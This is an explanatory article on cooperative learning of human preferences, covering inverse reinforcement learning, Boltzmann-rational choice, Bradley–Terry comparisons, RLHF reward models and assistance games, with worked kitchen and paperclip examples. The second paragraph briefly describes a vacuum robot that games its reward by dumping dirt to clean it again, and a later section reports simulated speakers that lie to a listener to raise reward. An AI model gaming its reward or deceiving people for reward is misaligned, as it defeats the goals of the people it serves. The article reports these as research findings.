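# Cooperative learning of human preferences: assistance games, deliberate teaching and how machines interpret it

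## Inferring what a person wants from what she does

Cooperative learning of human preferences is a branch of artificial intelligence research about machines that work for a person without a full statement of what she wants. The machine has to learn what she wants as it works, and she has a reason to make herself easy to understand because she would like good help. The usual formal setting comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes the person and the machine as players in a game with one shared reward.

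People are bad at writing down goals for a machine, even though that would be simpler than having it infer them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for cleaning up dirt, earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. The machine can instead work out the goal from the person's behaviour. This method is older than the cooperative approach and supplied most of its vocabulary.

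The example here is a household robot (the machine, from here on) helping a person in a kitchen. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the kettle being empty and the cup clean. An *action* is something that she or the machine can do in a state, such as filling the kettle. It leads to a new state, which may not be the intended one. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, high for a hot drink she likes and low for a flooded counter. A *strategy* (the technical papers mostly say "policy") is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its *value* is the total reward it produces on average over time, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes a cup today count for more than a cup tomorrow. Researchers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine receives the rewards and searches for a high-value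 strategy.

The machine in this kitchen does not know the rewards. The *reward parameter*, written θ, stands for the person's preferences and fixes the reward of every outcome. Here θ has only two possible values, "coffee lover" and "tea lover". In a realistic problem it might be a long list of weights on speed, cost, noise and mess. The machine's *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and a machine with no information about her tastes might start with 50% on each.

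### Inverse reinforcement learning

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked which reward function a person is optimising, given measurements of her behaviour over time. This problem is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They wanted to use it to model how humans and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward function to pursue (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Copying the person's behaviour may work badly because an expert's best strategy may be a poor one for a machine with a different body or abilities (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). For example, a one-armed robot on wheels cannot reach for the top shelf the way she does, but it can still pursue the same goal of getting a cup of coffee.

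IRL in this form assumes that the machine only watches, without asking questions or trying anything out. It also assumes that the person pursues her own goal as efficiently as she can, as if no one were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this second assumption "demonstration by expert". A person who fits it is a *literal human*.

Even when both assumptions hold, her behaviour does not settle what her reward is. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's central theorem. It covers the case in which the machine sees her whole strategy π, and it gives an exact test for whether a reward R makes that strategy optimal. For every action a,

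$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

R lists the reward of each state. P_π and P_a are tables of the chances of moving from one state to another, under her strategy π and under action a. Multiplying the inverse matrix by R gives the value of each state to someone who follows π. R passes the test if she would never do better by taking some other action once and then returning to π. Every R that passes is a possible explanation of her behaviour, and there are generally infinitely many.

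Amin and Singh trace this ambiguity to three causes. The first is that a reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, because someone who is indifferent to everything could act in any way. No further observation can rule it out. The second is that rewards have no fixed units. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) over four states produce the same behaviour as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), since multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding a constant changes no decision. Neither of these is a serious problem. The third cause is that the machine has seen too little. If the only tea in the house is a stale green one, a woman who makes coffee every morning may dislike tea in general or only that tea, and the machine can't find out which by watching her for more mornings in the same kitchen.

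Watching the person in a different kitchen might resolve this last ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that a learner can remove it completely with a small (logarithmic) number of settings, provided the learner can freely choose how actions lead to new states and watches the person act optimally in each setting. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits earlier papers with showing that, under a common model of noisy behaviour, two sufficiently different settings can be enough. Someone still has to arrange those settings and get the person to act in them.

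The ambiguity often matters very little, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), because a machine that only needs a good strategy can use any reward with the same optimal strategies as the true one. It becomes a problem when the machine enters a new environment where the rewards that fit the observed behaviour favour different actions. For cases where the machine must still choose a single reward, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* offered heuristics that favour the reward under which the observed strategy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. Later critics objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes bad, so requiring the demonstrated strategy to clearly outperform every alternative is too strict.

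### Noisy choices and the machine's belief

The standard way to allow for mistakes is the *Boltzmann-rational* model of choice. The person tends to pick better options, and the tendency grows with the difference in reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common language for many kinds of human feedback. In its simplest form, the probability that she picks option c, if her preferences are θ, is

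$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))}$$

where r_θ(c) is what the option is worth to her and the sum runs over everything she could have picked. The number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best option. When an action has consequences that play out later, its long-run value takes the place of the immediate reward.

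Jeon and colleagues give one derivation of the exponential form. If the modeller assumes only that a person gets, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, then the distribution over the person's choices that adds the least further information (the one with maximum entropy) is the Boltzmann distribution. A wider margin means a smaller β.

With this rule the machine can learn from a single cup. Say that coffee is worth 1 and tea 0 to a coffee lover, that the values are the other way round for a tea lover, and that the machine starts at 50/50. She makes coffee. At β = 1 a coffee lover does that with probability e/(e + 1), which is 0.73, and a tea lover does it by mistake with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of what the machine saw, then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

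$$P(\text{coffee lover} \mid \text{coffee}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73$$

At β = 3 the same observation raises the belief to 0.95, because a tea lover who is that reliable would rarely choose coffee. If the mornings are independent given θ, each cup of coffee multiplies the odds on "coffee lover" by exp(β), so three cups from a β = 1 person also raise the belief to 0.95. At β = 0 her choices don't change the belief.

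Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same kind of update to full demonstrations to get a probability distribution over reward functions. This handles the ambiguity better than a tie-breaking rule because the machine keeps every reward function that fits, weighted by its probability. But if two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann behaviour, no amount of data can distinguish them, and only the prior can favour one over the other. β and the rewards also enter the formula only as a product, so a careless person with strong preferences and a careful person with mild ones can behave in exactly the same way.

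The rule accounts for only some kinds of mistake. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that practitioners usually hold β fixed, which treats errors as uniform random noise, whereas many human errors lean in one direction. Their method lowers β for any answer that a language model judges likely to reflect a cognitive bias, so that the answer counts for less. This helped in their tests, though they simulated the biased answers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the rule describes a failure to optimise and is not in itself a model of learning or exploration. If she tries the tea one morning to find out whether she likes it, the machine can only treat her choice as evidence for "tea lover".

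### Comparisons are the same rule with two options

Much of today's preference learning uses no demonstrations. A person looks at two options and says which she prefers. The standard model for such answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which its two namesakes published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It is the Boltzmann rule with two options in the sum:

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_1)}{\exp(\beta r_1) + \exp(\beta r_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta (r_1 - r_2))}$$

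So the coffee lover's 0.73 was already a Bradley–Terry prediction for a reward gap of 1 at β = 1. A lead of about 174 points on chess's Elo scale gives the same odds.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this work at scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A neural network assigned a reward to every moment of a clip, and the formula used the total for each clip to predict the person's choice. Training adjusted the network until the predicted choices matched the human ones. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because the formula predicts an error rate that approaches zero as the gap between the totals grows, while real people keep making mistakes at some constant rate. Reward models for language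 models still use the pairwise version, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes. These reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers.

Jeon and colleagues make the link with IRL explicit. In a comparison, the person chooses between two courses of behaviour on a screen, while in a demonstration she implicitly chooses among all the courses of behaviour she could have shown. They illustrate this with a small grid that has a rug to avoid and a goal to reach. A comparison of two paths that both end at the goal can reveal that she wants the rug left alone, but not that she wants to reach the goal. A demonstration carries information about both, because she has also chosen it over all the paths that never reach the goal. In their experiments, it was better to ask for demonstrations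 early on, when the machine knew little, and for comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Comparisons also leave some ambiguity, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises formally. In the simplest case, adding the same amount to both rewards in the formula doesn't change the prediction.

### Acting on a belief, and responding to another player

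A machine that must act on its belief faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden from the decision-maker. Here the hidden part is θ. To act well, the machine needs no information about the past beyond its current belief about θ and the state it can see.

Actions in a POMDP can be worth taking for the information they provide. Suppose that serving the right drink gives a reward of 1 and serving the wrong one gives 0. Asking her first gets a truthful answer but annoys her, which reduces the reward by 0.1. If the probability that she wants coffee is 0.73, the expected reward is 0.73 for serving coffee straight away and 0.9 for asking, so the machine should ask. If the probability is 0.95, it should serve coffee without asking.

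The other idea is the *best response*, a game theory term for the strategy that earns a player the most given the other player's strategy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it to say exactly when a machine should use IRL. In their setting, the machine first watches the person and later acts alone on her behalf. If she demonstrates as a literal human, the machine's best response is to infer θ by IRL and then act on the average of its belief.

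But her best response to a machine like that may be to teach it deliberately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that brewing a cup of coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach a robot to get coffee. She would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

In the kitchen example, suppose the coffee lover finds a pot of tea on the table one morning, and the effort of making coffee would reduce its value to her by 1.2. Coffee is then worth −0.2 to her and the tea 0, so a literal human pours the tea. A machine that starts at 50/50 with β = 3 and knows about the effort then lowers its belief in "coffee lover" to 0.39 and brings her tea from the next day on. If she makes coffee instead, she loses 0.2 that day, but the belief rises above 0.99 and she gets coffee every morning after that. Anyone who knew that the machine was learning would make the coffee.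 The Boltzmann rule nevertheless treats this sensible choice as a mistake that a coffee lover makes about 35% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when a machine plays its best response to a literal human, the person can sometimes do better by no longer acting literally. They expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly instead of ones that earn the most reward. A machine that runs IRL would then rely on a false assumption about these users.

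## A game with one reward that only the human knows

If people teach their machines, a machine needs a model in which teaching makes sense for a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built such a model by treating the person as a player in a game instead of a source of data. In an *assistance game*, which they introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is.

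### The elements and the order of play

Formally, an assistance game is

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

where the superscripts H and R stand for human and robot.

- S is the set of world states, which both players can see.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and to the machine. They can differ, as when only she can reach the top shelf.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
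- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions if her preferences are θ.
- P_0 is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. It also serves as the machine's initial belief, and both players know it.
- γ is the discount factor.

The game starts with an initial state and a θ drawn at random from P_0, and only the human learns θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each then sees what the other did, both receive the reward, and the world moves to a new state. Turn-taking is a special case in which the player whose turn it isn't can only wait.

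The machine earns the reward without seeing it. Its strategy π^R can depend on past states and actions, while the human's strategy π^H can also depend on θ. If the machine could read off a score after every cup it served, it could work out θ from the scores and would have much less need of her behaviour. The two strategies together make up a joint strategy, and its value is what the pair earns on average:

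$$V(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

The average covers both θ and the chance events during play. An optimal joint strategy therefore works best on average across all the people the machine might have met, and it may serve someone with very unusual tastes poorly.

This definition doesn't mention teaching, asking or learning, but they can increase the sum because it includes later rewards. Those rewards depend on what the machine does later, which depends on its belief, which depends on what the human does now. In the kitchen with the pot of tea, making coffee reduced the coffee lover's reward by 0.2 on the first day but got her a drink worth 1 instead of 0 on every later morning. The gains from later mornings add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 0.2 whenever γ is above 1/6, so teaching is then worthwhile. If she were moving out the next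 day, she would gain nothing by teaching and should pour the tea.

The machine earns her reward without knowing what that reward is, so it gains from watching her closely, and sometimes from giving up a little reward for information, like the 0.1 it lost by asking a question in the kitchen. Neither player gains from misleading the other, since they have the same payoff.

### Serving her reward without adopting it

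Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object to the alternative of having the machine infer the human's reward function and then pursue it as its own. They argue that if a person wants coffee in the morning, the robot should aim to get her coffee, not to have coffee itself.

In an assistance game, the machine has one fixed objective, which is to earn reward for the human. The reward function scores states of the shared world, including who is holding the cup. As the machine learns about θ, its estimate of what the objective requires changes, but the objective does not. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes three principles for AI systems in general. The first expresses the same idea, that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The other two are that the machine starts out uncertain about those preferences and that human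 behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

### An earlier model with the human as part of the environment

The idea of a machine that helps with an unknown goal predates 2016. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describe an assistant that sees the state of the world and everything a person does, but not her goal, such as cooking a particular dish or opening a particular folder. The person and the assistant take turns, and all rewards count from her point of view. Fern and colleagues call this a hidden-goal Markov decision process.

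Fern and colleagues' model already has most of the parts of an assistance game, but their definition also includes the person's strategy, as a fixed table of how likely she is to take each action in each state for each goal. The strategy "need not be optimal in any sense", but the assistant has to know it or learn it. The assistant updates its belief about her goal by Bayes' rule, using the table in place of the Boltzmann formula. Its task is then an ordinary POMDP in which the goal is the hidden part of the state. Fern and colleagues prove that this task is PSPACE-complete even if actions always have predictable effects, which puts it in the same difficulty class as POMDPs in general. But their proof uses unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help.

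In easier cases, a simple method limits how many offers the user turns down. Suppose that the assistant can offer a helpful step before each of her actions, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder, and that she can turn down a wrong offer without extra effort. She accepts an offer if it fits her goal. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything she has done and offers the step that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities. Each time she turns down an offer, goals with at least half of the remaining probability drop off the list. With eight equally likely folders, she will turn down at most three offers. In tests with people in two game-like environments, and in a third test of folder navigation on a real desktop, assistants based on the wider framework substantially reduced users' effort.

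The person in this model can benefit from help, but she can't change how she acts to get more of it, because her actions depend only on the current state and her goal, not on what the assistant has learned so far. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), treats models with a fixed human strategy as a special case of the assistance game. Once her strategy can respond to the assistant's, the assistant no longer faces a fixed environment, because what it does now may change how she behaves later.

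In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) give the human a more limited role, in which she adapts to the machine but doesn't set out to teach it. At the beginning of each episode, the machine commits to a strategy. The human sees it and plays either a best response or a Boltzmann-rational one. In their example, she walks through a maze while the machine unlocks doors, so its choice of doors in effect determines the maze in which she demonstrates her preferences. This is one way to address the ambiguity that remains when a machine watches someone in only one setting, because the machine can arrange different settings itself. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that it can learn the reward efficiently if its strategies have enough influence on where her actions lead.

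### One coordinator in place of two players

Finding the best joint strategy looks much harder than solving a POMDP. When teammates each have private information, a player generally has to track what the others believe, including what they believe about her own beliefs. The general problem is a decentralised POMDP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists it as NEXP-complete when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states, compared with PSPACE-complete for an ordinary POMDP. In practice, the running time of exact methods can grow doubly exponentially with the size of a decentralised problem.

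Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that assistance games escape the worst of this. Their proof uses a device from control theory, an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. In an assistance game, that means the states and the actions, but not θ. At each step the coordinator hands the machine an action and hands the human a *decision rule*, which assigns an action to every possible θ. In the kitchen the rule might be "make coffee if you are a coffee lover and tea if you are a tea lover". The human looks up her own θ and does what the rule prescribes. The coordinator sees which action she took and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. If δ is the decision rule and a is her action, then

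$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta) = a]}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta') = a]}$$

where the bold 1 equals 1 if the rule assigns action a to that θ and 0 otherwise. In other words, the coordinator rules out every θ for which she would have done something else and rescales the rest.

The problem now has a single decision-maker that can see everything except θ, so it is a POMDP. Each of its |S| × |Θ| states pairs a world state with a value of θ. In a general decentralised problem, each state would also have to include every player's history of private observations.

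The reduction works only if the coordinator can do exactly as well as the two players can. Any joint strategy has a matching plan for the coordinator, who can copy the machine's strategy directly and turn the human's strategy into a decision rule for each history. The players can also carry out any plan the coordinator has. The coordinator uses only information they share, so each player can work out the coordinator's whole move. The machine then carries out its own part, and the human applies her rule to θ and takes the resulting action. One conference reviewer of the 2016 paper doubted that the machine could imitate a coordinator whose moves include a rule for the human. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation sets out both directions of the argument.

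An optimal strategy in a POMDP needs nothing from the past beyond the current belief, and the coordinator's belief about θ is the same as the machine's. So there is an optimal joint strategy in which the machine's action depends only on the current state and its belief, and the human's action depends only on the state, the machine's belief and θ. If two different mornings leave the machine with the same belief and the kitchen in the same state, the machine makes the same next move. The human can keep track of the machine's belief because she has seen everything it has seen and knows its initial belief. Since the machine has no private information, there is no regress of beliefs about beliefs.

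The drawback is that the coordinator must choose among |A^R| × |A^H|^|Θ| combinations of a machine action and a human decision rule at every step. With two drinks and two types of person, there are only four decision rules. With five actions on each side and ten possible values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ rules, or almost ten million, and nearly 49 million combinations. Later algorithms avoid searching through all of them.

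The reduction also assumes that the two players settle their joint strategy before chance draws θ. This is a strong assumption, because a real coffee lover has had her tastes for years before she meets the machine, and nobody has given her a rule to follow. In the kitchen, one of the four decision rules is "make tea if you are a coffee lover and coffee if you are a tea lover", which identifies her type just as reliably as the natural rule does. If the machine expects one of these rules and she follows the other, it will get her drink wrong every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that programming both players with a joint strategy is clearly infeasible, though they think the computed strategies might help to train people to be better teachers. They leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*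 (2026) presents a repeated version of the game in which the human and the assistant can learn near-optimal strategies over many rounds.

Another reviewer of the original paper found it strange that both players should know the distribution of θ, when the human simply has her preferences, and suggested reading P_0 as the machine's starting belief. That reading is probably more natural, but the human still has to know that belief to predict what her actions will teach the machine.

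### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that teaching can work better than a good demonstration. The example is what they call an apprenticeship game, a type of assistance game in which the human acts during a learning phase and the machine acts alone in a deployment phase. Here each phase lasts one action.

The pair are making office supplies. The human can make two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. Writing paperclips first, her options are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The machine is much faster and can make (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0). The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and says how much she cares about paperclips relative to staples. A bundle of p paperclips and q staples is worth

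$$\theta p + (1 - \theta) q$$

The machine starts with a uniform belief, so that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

A literal human maximises the value of her own two items. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. So she makes two staples if θ is below ½ and two paperclips if it is above ½. At exactly ½ all three options tie, and in the example she makes one of each.

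Now take a machine that expects a literal human. If she makes two staples, it concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and ½, with an average of ¼. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the deployment phase of an apprenticeship game the machine should act as if θ were equal to its average. The reason is easy to see here, because the value of a bundle is linear in θ, so the average value of a bundle is its value at the average θ. At θ = ¼, ninety staples are worth 67.5, fifty of each are worth 50 and ninety paperclips are worth 22.5. The machine makes staples. The other cases work in the same way:

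| Human makes | Machine's belief about θ | Machine makes | Reward for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | between 0 and ½, average ¼ | (0, 90) | 92(1 − θ) |
| (1, 1) | exactly ½ | (50, 50) | 51 |
| (2, 0) | between ½ and 1, average ¾ | (90, 0) | 92θ |

A human who knows how the machine will respond is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips. She should switch from staples to one of each at the point where they are worth the same:

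$$92(1 - \theta) = 51 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

The switch to paperclips is symmetric and occurs where 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between the two switching points she should make one of each, whereas a literal human does so only at θ = ½.

At θ = 0.49, for example, a literal human makes two staples worth 1.02. The machine adds ninety more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one paperclip and one staple, she gets 1, which is 0.02 less, but the machine then makes fifty of each and the total is 51.

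The machine has no reason to change its responses once she starts doing this. One of each now implies that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but the average is still ½, so fifty of each is still the best choice. The two strategies are therefore best responses to each other.

This proves the theorem that the previous section mentioned. Write π^E for the expert demonstrations of a literal human and br(·) for the best response to a strategy. There are apprenticeship games in which

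$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E$$

Expert demonstration is not always the best response to a machine that expects it. The theorem establishes only that there are games where it isn't, not how common they are or how much reward is at stake in them.

In this example, teaching raises the average reward over all values of θ only slightly, from 69 with literal demonstrations to about 69.27. The whole gain comes from the 11% of cases near the middle, where the average reward rises from 48.5 to 51. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the term "oracle value" for what a pair could earn if the machine also knew θ, which is about 69.28 here. One well-chosen action out of three therefore closes almost the entire gap between literal demonstrations and the oracle value.

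A third reviewer asked whether the result depends on the human and the machine having different abilities. In this example it does. The machine can make 100 items if it splits its effort and only 90 if it doesn't, while the human makes two either way. If the machine's even option were (45, 45), the total would be 46 if the human made one of each, and 92(1 − θ) equals 46 only at θ = ½, so literal demonstration would be a best response. But different abilities are only one possible source of the incentive to teach. In the experiment that accompanied the theorem, both players control the same robot.

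### A simulated teacher on a grid

The experiment is a navigation task on a two-dimensional grid. For the first half of the time, the human steers a robot from the middle of the grid while the machine watches. The machine then takes over, starting from a random square. Some areas are worth more than others, and the machine has to learn which. It is given the locations of 3 or 10 reference points, and each square has *features* that measure how close it is to each point. A square's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and θ is the list of weights, each between −1 and 1.

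The "human" in this experiment was a program. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random values of θ and had the program give two kinds of demonstration for each. The expert demonstration earned as much reward as possible along the way. The instructive demonstration approximated the best response to the machine's learning method. That method was a standard form of IRL that assumes a noisily optimal person and searches for rewards that would explain the features she collected.

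An exact best response would have taken too much computation, so they used a shortcut. Let φ(τ) be the total of each feature along a path τ, and let φ_θ be the totals that the machine would expect, on average, from a person with parameter θ. The simulated human picks the path

$$\tau^H = \arg\max_\tau \; \phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward she earns on the path. The second is a penalty if the path looks unusual for someone with her preferences, and η sets the weight of this penalty. The researchers tuned η before the game began.

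On a map with two good areas, one slightly better than the other, the human giving an expert demonstration goes straight to the better area and stays there. The machine learns little beyond where the best spot is. In the instructive demonstration, the human visits both areas, which earns slightly less reward but teaches the machine much more about the map.

The main measure was regret, the reward that the machine loses because it acts on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. The researchers also measured how far the estimated rewards were from the true ones, and how differently a noisy person would move under the two (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over paths). Lower is better on all three. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages:

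| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Divergence between paths | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations cut regret by about 98% with 3 features and by about 73% with 10. A single path conveys limited information, so it is harder to teach ten weights than three. Yet with 10 features, the estimated rewards were still almost as far from the true ones as before. A plausible explanation is that the machine learned what it needed for good decisions and stayed wrong about weights that seldom affected them.

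These are large effects, but the conditions favoured teaching. The simulated human knew exactly how the machine would interpret her and could calculate its expectations, whereas a real person would have to guess them. One reviewer regretted the lack of real data, and experiments with people came later. Another wondered whether the advantage arose because the machine saw only one path. That is probably part of the reason, since an expert who started from many different squares would sometimes end up in the second-best area, showing that it was good too.

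In a follow-up, the researchers kept the instructive teacher but varied how close to optimal the machine expected her to be, using a parameter that plays the role of β. Regret was lowest at a moderate setting. At β = 0, the machine learns nothing from her. At a very high β, it assumes that she always takes the best path, and many values of θ lead to the same path. On the map with two good areas, a perfect person heads for the better one whether the other is nearly as good or worthless. A machine that expects some noise expects her to spend more time in the second area if it is worth more to her, so she can show its worth by going there.

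## A human who chooses actions in order to teach

The simulated teacher on the grid could calculate exactly how the machine would interpret each path, but real people have to guess. Psychologists have studied how people choose examples and demonstrations to teach one another. The teacher in their models resembles the human who teaches in an assistance game, although the two can have different goals.

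### Informative actions and three possible aims

An action is informative if it raises the machine's belief in the reward parameter that the person really has. Measured in bits, the gain is

$$I(a; \theta) = \log_2 \frac{P(\theta \mid a)}{P(\theta)} = \log_2 \frac{P(a \mid \theta)}{P(a)}$$

where P(θ) is the machine's belief in her true θ before the action and P(θ | a) its belief afterwards. The second form follows from Bayes' rule, with P(a) as the average probability of the action over everyone the machine might be dealing with. So an action informs the machine if, according to the machine's model, people with her preferences take it more often than people in general do. The same cup of coffee can inform one machine and mislead another that has a different model.

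On the morning with the pot of tea, the machine gains 0.99 bits of information if the human makes coffee, almost the one bit needed to distinguish two equally likely types. If the human pours the tea, as a literal coffee lover would, the gain is −0.35 bits, because the machine's belief moves away from the truth.

A person choosing an action might have any of these aims:

- Doing the task: she picks the action with the highest reward to her, r_θ(a), as a literal human does.
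- Making the machine's belief correct: she picks the action with the highest P(θ | a), whatever it costs her.
- Earning the most as a team: she picks the action with the highest total of r_θ(a) and all the later rewards that follow from what the machine then believes.

With the pot of tea on the table, she would choose tea under the first aim and coffee under the other two. If she is moving out the next day, she would choose coffee only under the second aim.

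Correct beliefs and high reward can also conflict when the machine still has to act. In the paperclip example, suppose a person has θ = 0.49 and the machine expects a literal human. If she makes two staples, the machine correctly concludes that θ is below ½, but it then acts on the average of that range, ¼. The pair gets more reward if she makes one paperclip and one staple, because the machine then concludes that θ is exactly ½, which is false and rules out her real preferences but is much closer to 0.49. A machine that allowed for her teaching would interpret one of each as a range of values that includes 0.49, so the action with the higher reward would also give it a true belief.

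In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated a similar conflict with messages instead of demonstrations. A listener picks one of three objects, drawn from nine combinations of colour and shape. Each feature has a value (green is worth 2, blue −2, a circle 1), and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. The speaker knows all the values but can send only one message, which assigns a value to one feature and may be false. The listener believes the message and picks an object by the Boltzmann rule with β = 3.

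A lie can help here because the listener's choice is noisy. Suppose that only one of the three objects is a circle, that it is the best of the three, and that the listener expects 0 from any feature it has not heard about. If the speaker says truthfully that circles are worth 1, the listener picks the circle with probability 0.91. If she says that they are worth 2, the probability is 0.995. Sumers and colleagues compared speakers with different aims over all 84 possible sets of three objects:

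| Speaker's aim | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Reward on the current set | Reward if the listener then faces any set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| One particular choice | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Highest reward | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The speaker who aimed for reward earned more than twice as much on the current choice as the one who aimed for a correct belief, but usually did so by lying. The lies left the listener slightly worse prepared for other choices. The two aims conflicted less when the speaker considered all nine objects. A reward-seeking speaker who always sent the best available message then told only the truth (that green is worth 2), and the listener earned 1.28 on average across sets of three. A speaker interested only in correct beliefs also told the truth, but the average was 0.54 because it rated all true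 facts equally and picked one at random. For someone who expects to live with a machine for years, both aims therefore probably lead to honesty and differ mainly in which facts are worth teaching. However, the simulations involved no people, and the listener never suspected exaggeration.

### A teacher and a learner who allow for each other

The best-known psychological model of teaching by example uses the second aim. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher who knows a concept h and chooses examples d to convey it. The teacher favours examples according to how strongly they would make the learner believe in h:

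$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

The learner applies Bayes' rule, but with the teacher's choices as the likelihood:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\, P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\, P(h')}$$

The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At α = 0 she picks at random among the true examples, and as α grows without limit she picks only the best. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1 throughout, so she is twice as likely to choose an example that produces twice the belief.

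Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks true examples at random, work out what the learner would believe and what the teacher would then choose, and repeat until the answers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues claim only that the solution describes what people end up doing, not that people carry out these steps in their heads.

To illustrate, they use a game in which the teacher conveys a segment of a line by labelling two points as inside or outside it. The same game can be played with coffee. Suppose that coffee comes in three strengths, and that the machine knows the person likes at least one of them and that the strengths she likes are next to each other. This leaves six types of person, all equally likely at first. She teaches by tasting two cups and nodding or shaking her head at each. Whatever her type, there are three pairs she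 can honestly show, and a random teacher would pick each with probability ⅓. The first round gives these numbers for three of the types:

| She likes | She shows | Literal machine's belief in her type | Probability that she shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | weak yes, strong yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | weak yes, medium yes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | medium yes, strong yes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
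| Weak and medium | any true pair | 1/2 | 1/3 each |
| Weak only | weak yes, medium no | 1 | 2/5 |
| Weak only | medium no, strong no | 1 | 2/5 |
| Weak only | weak yes, strong no | 1/2 | 1/5 |

A person who likes all three does best to taste the weakest and the strongest, because only her type likes both. Each of the other two pairs would leave a second type possible. Dividing 1, ½ and ½ by their total of 2 gives the probabilities in the last column.

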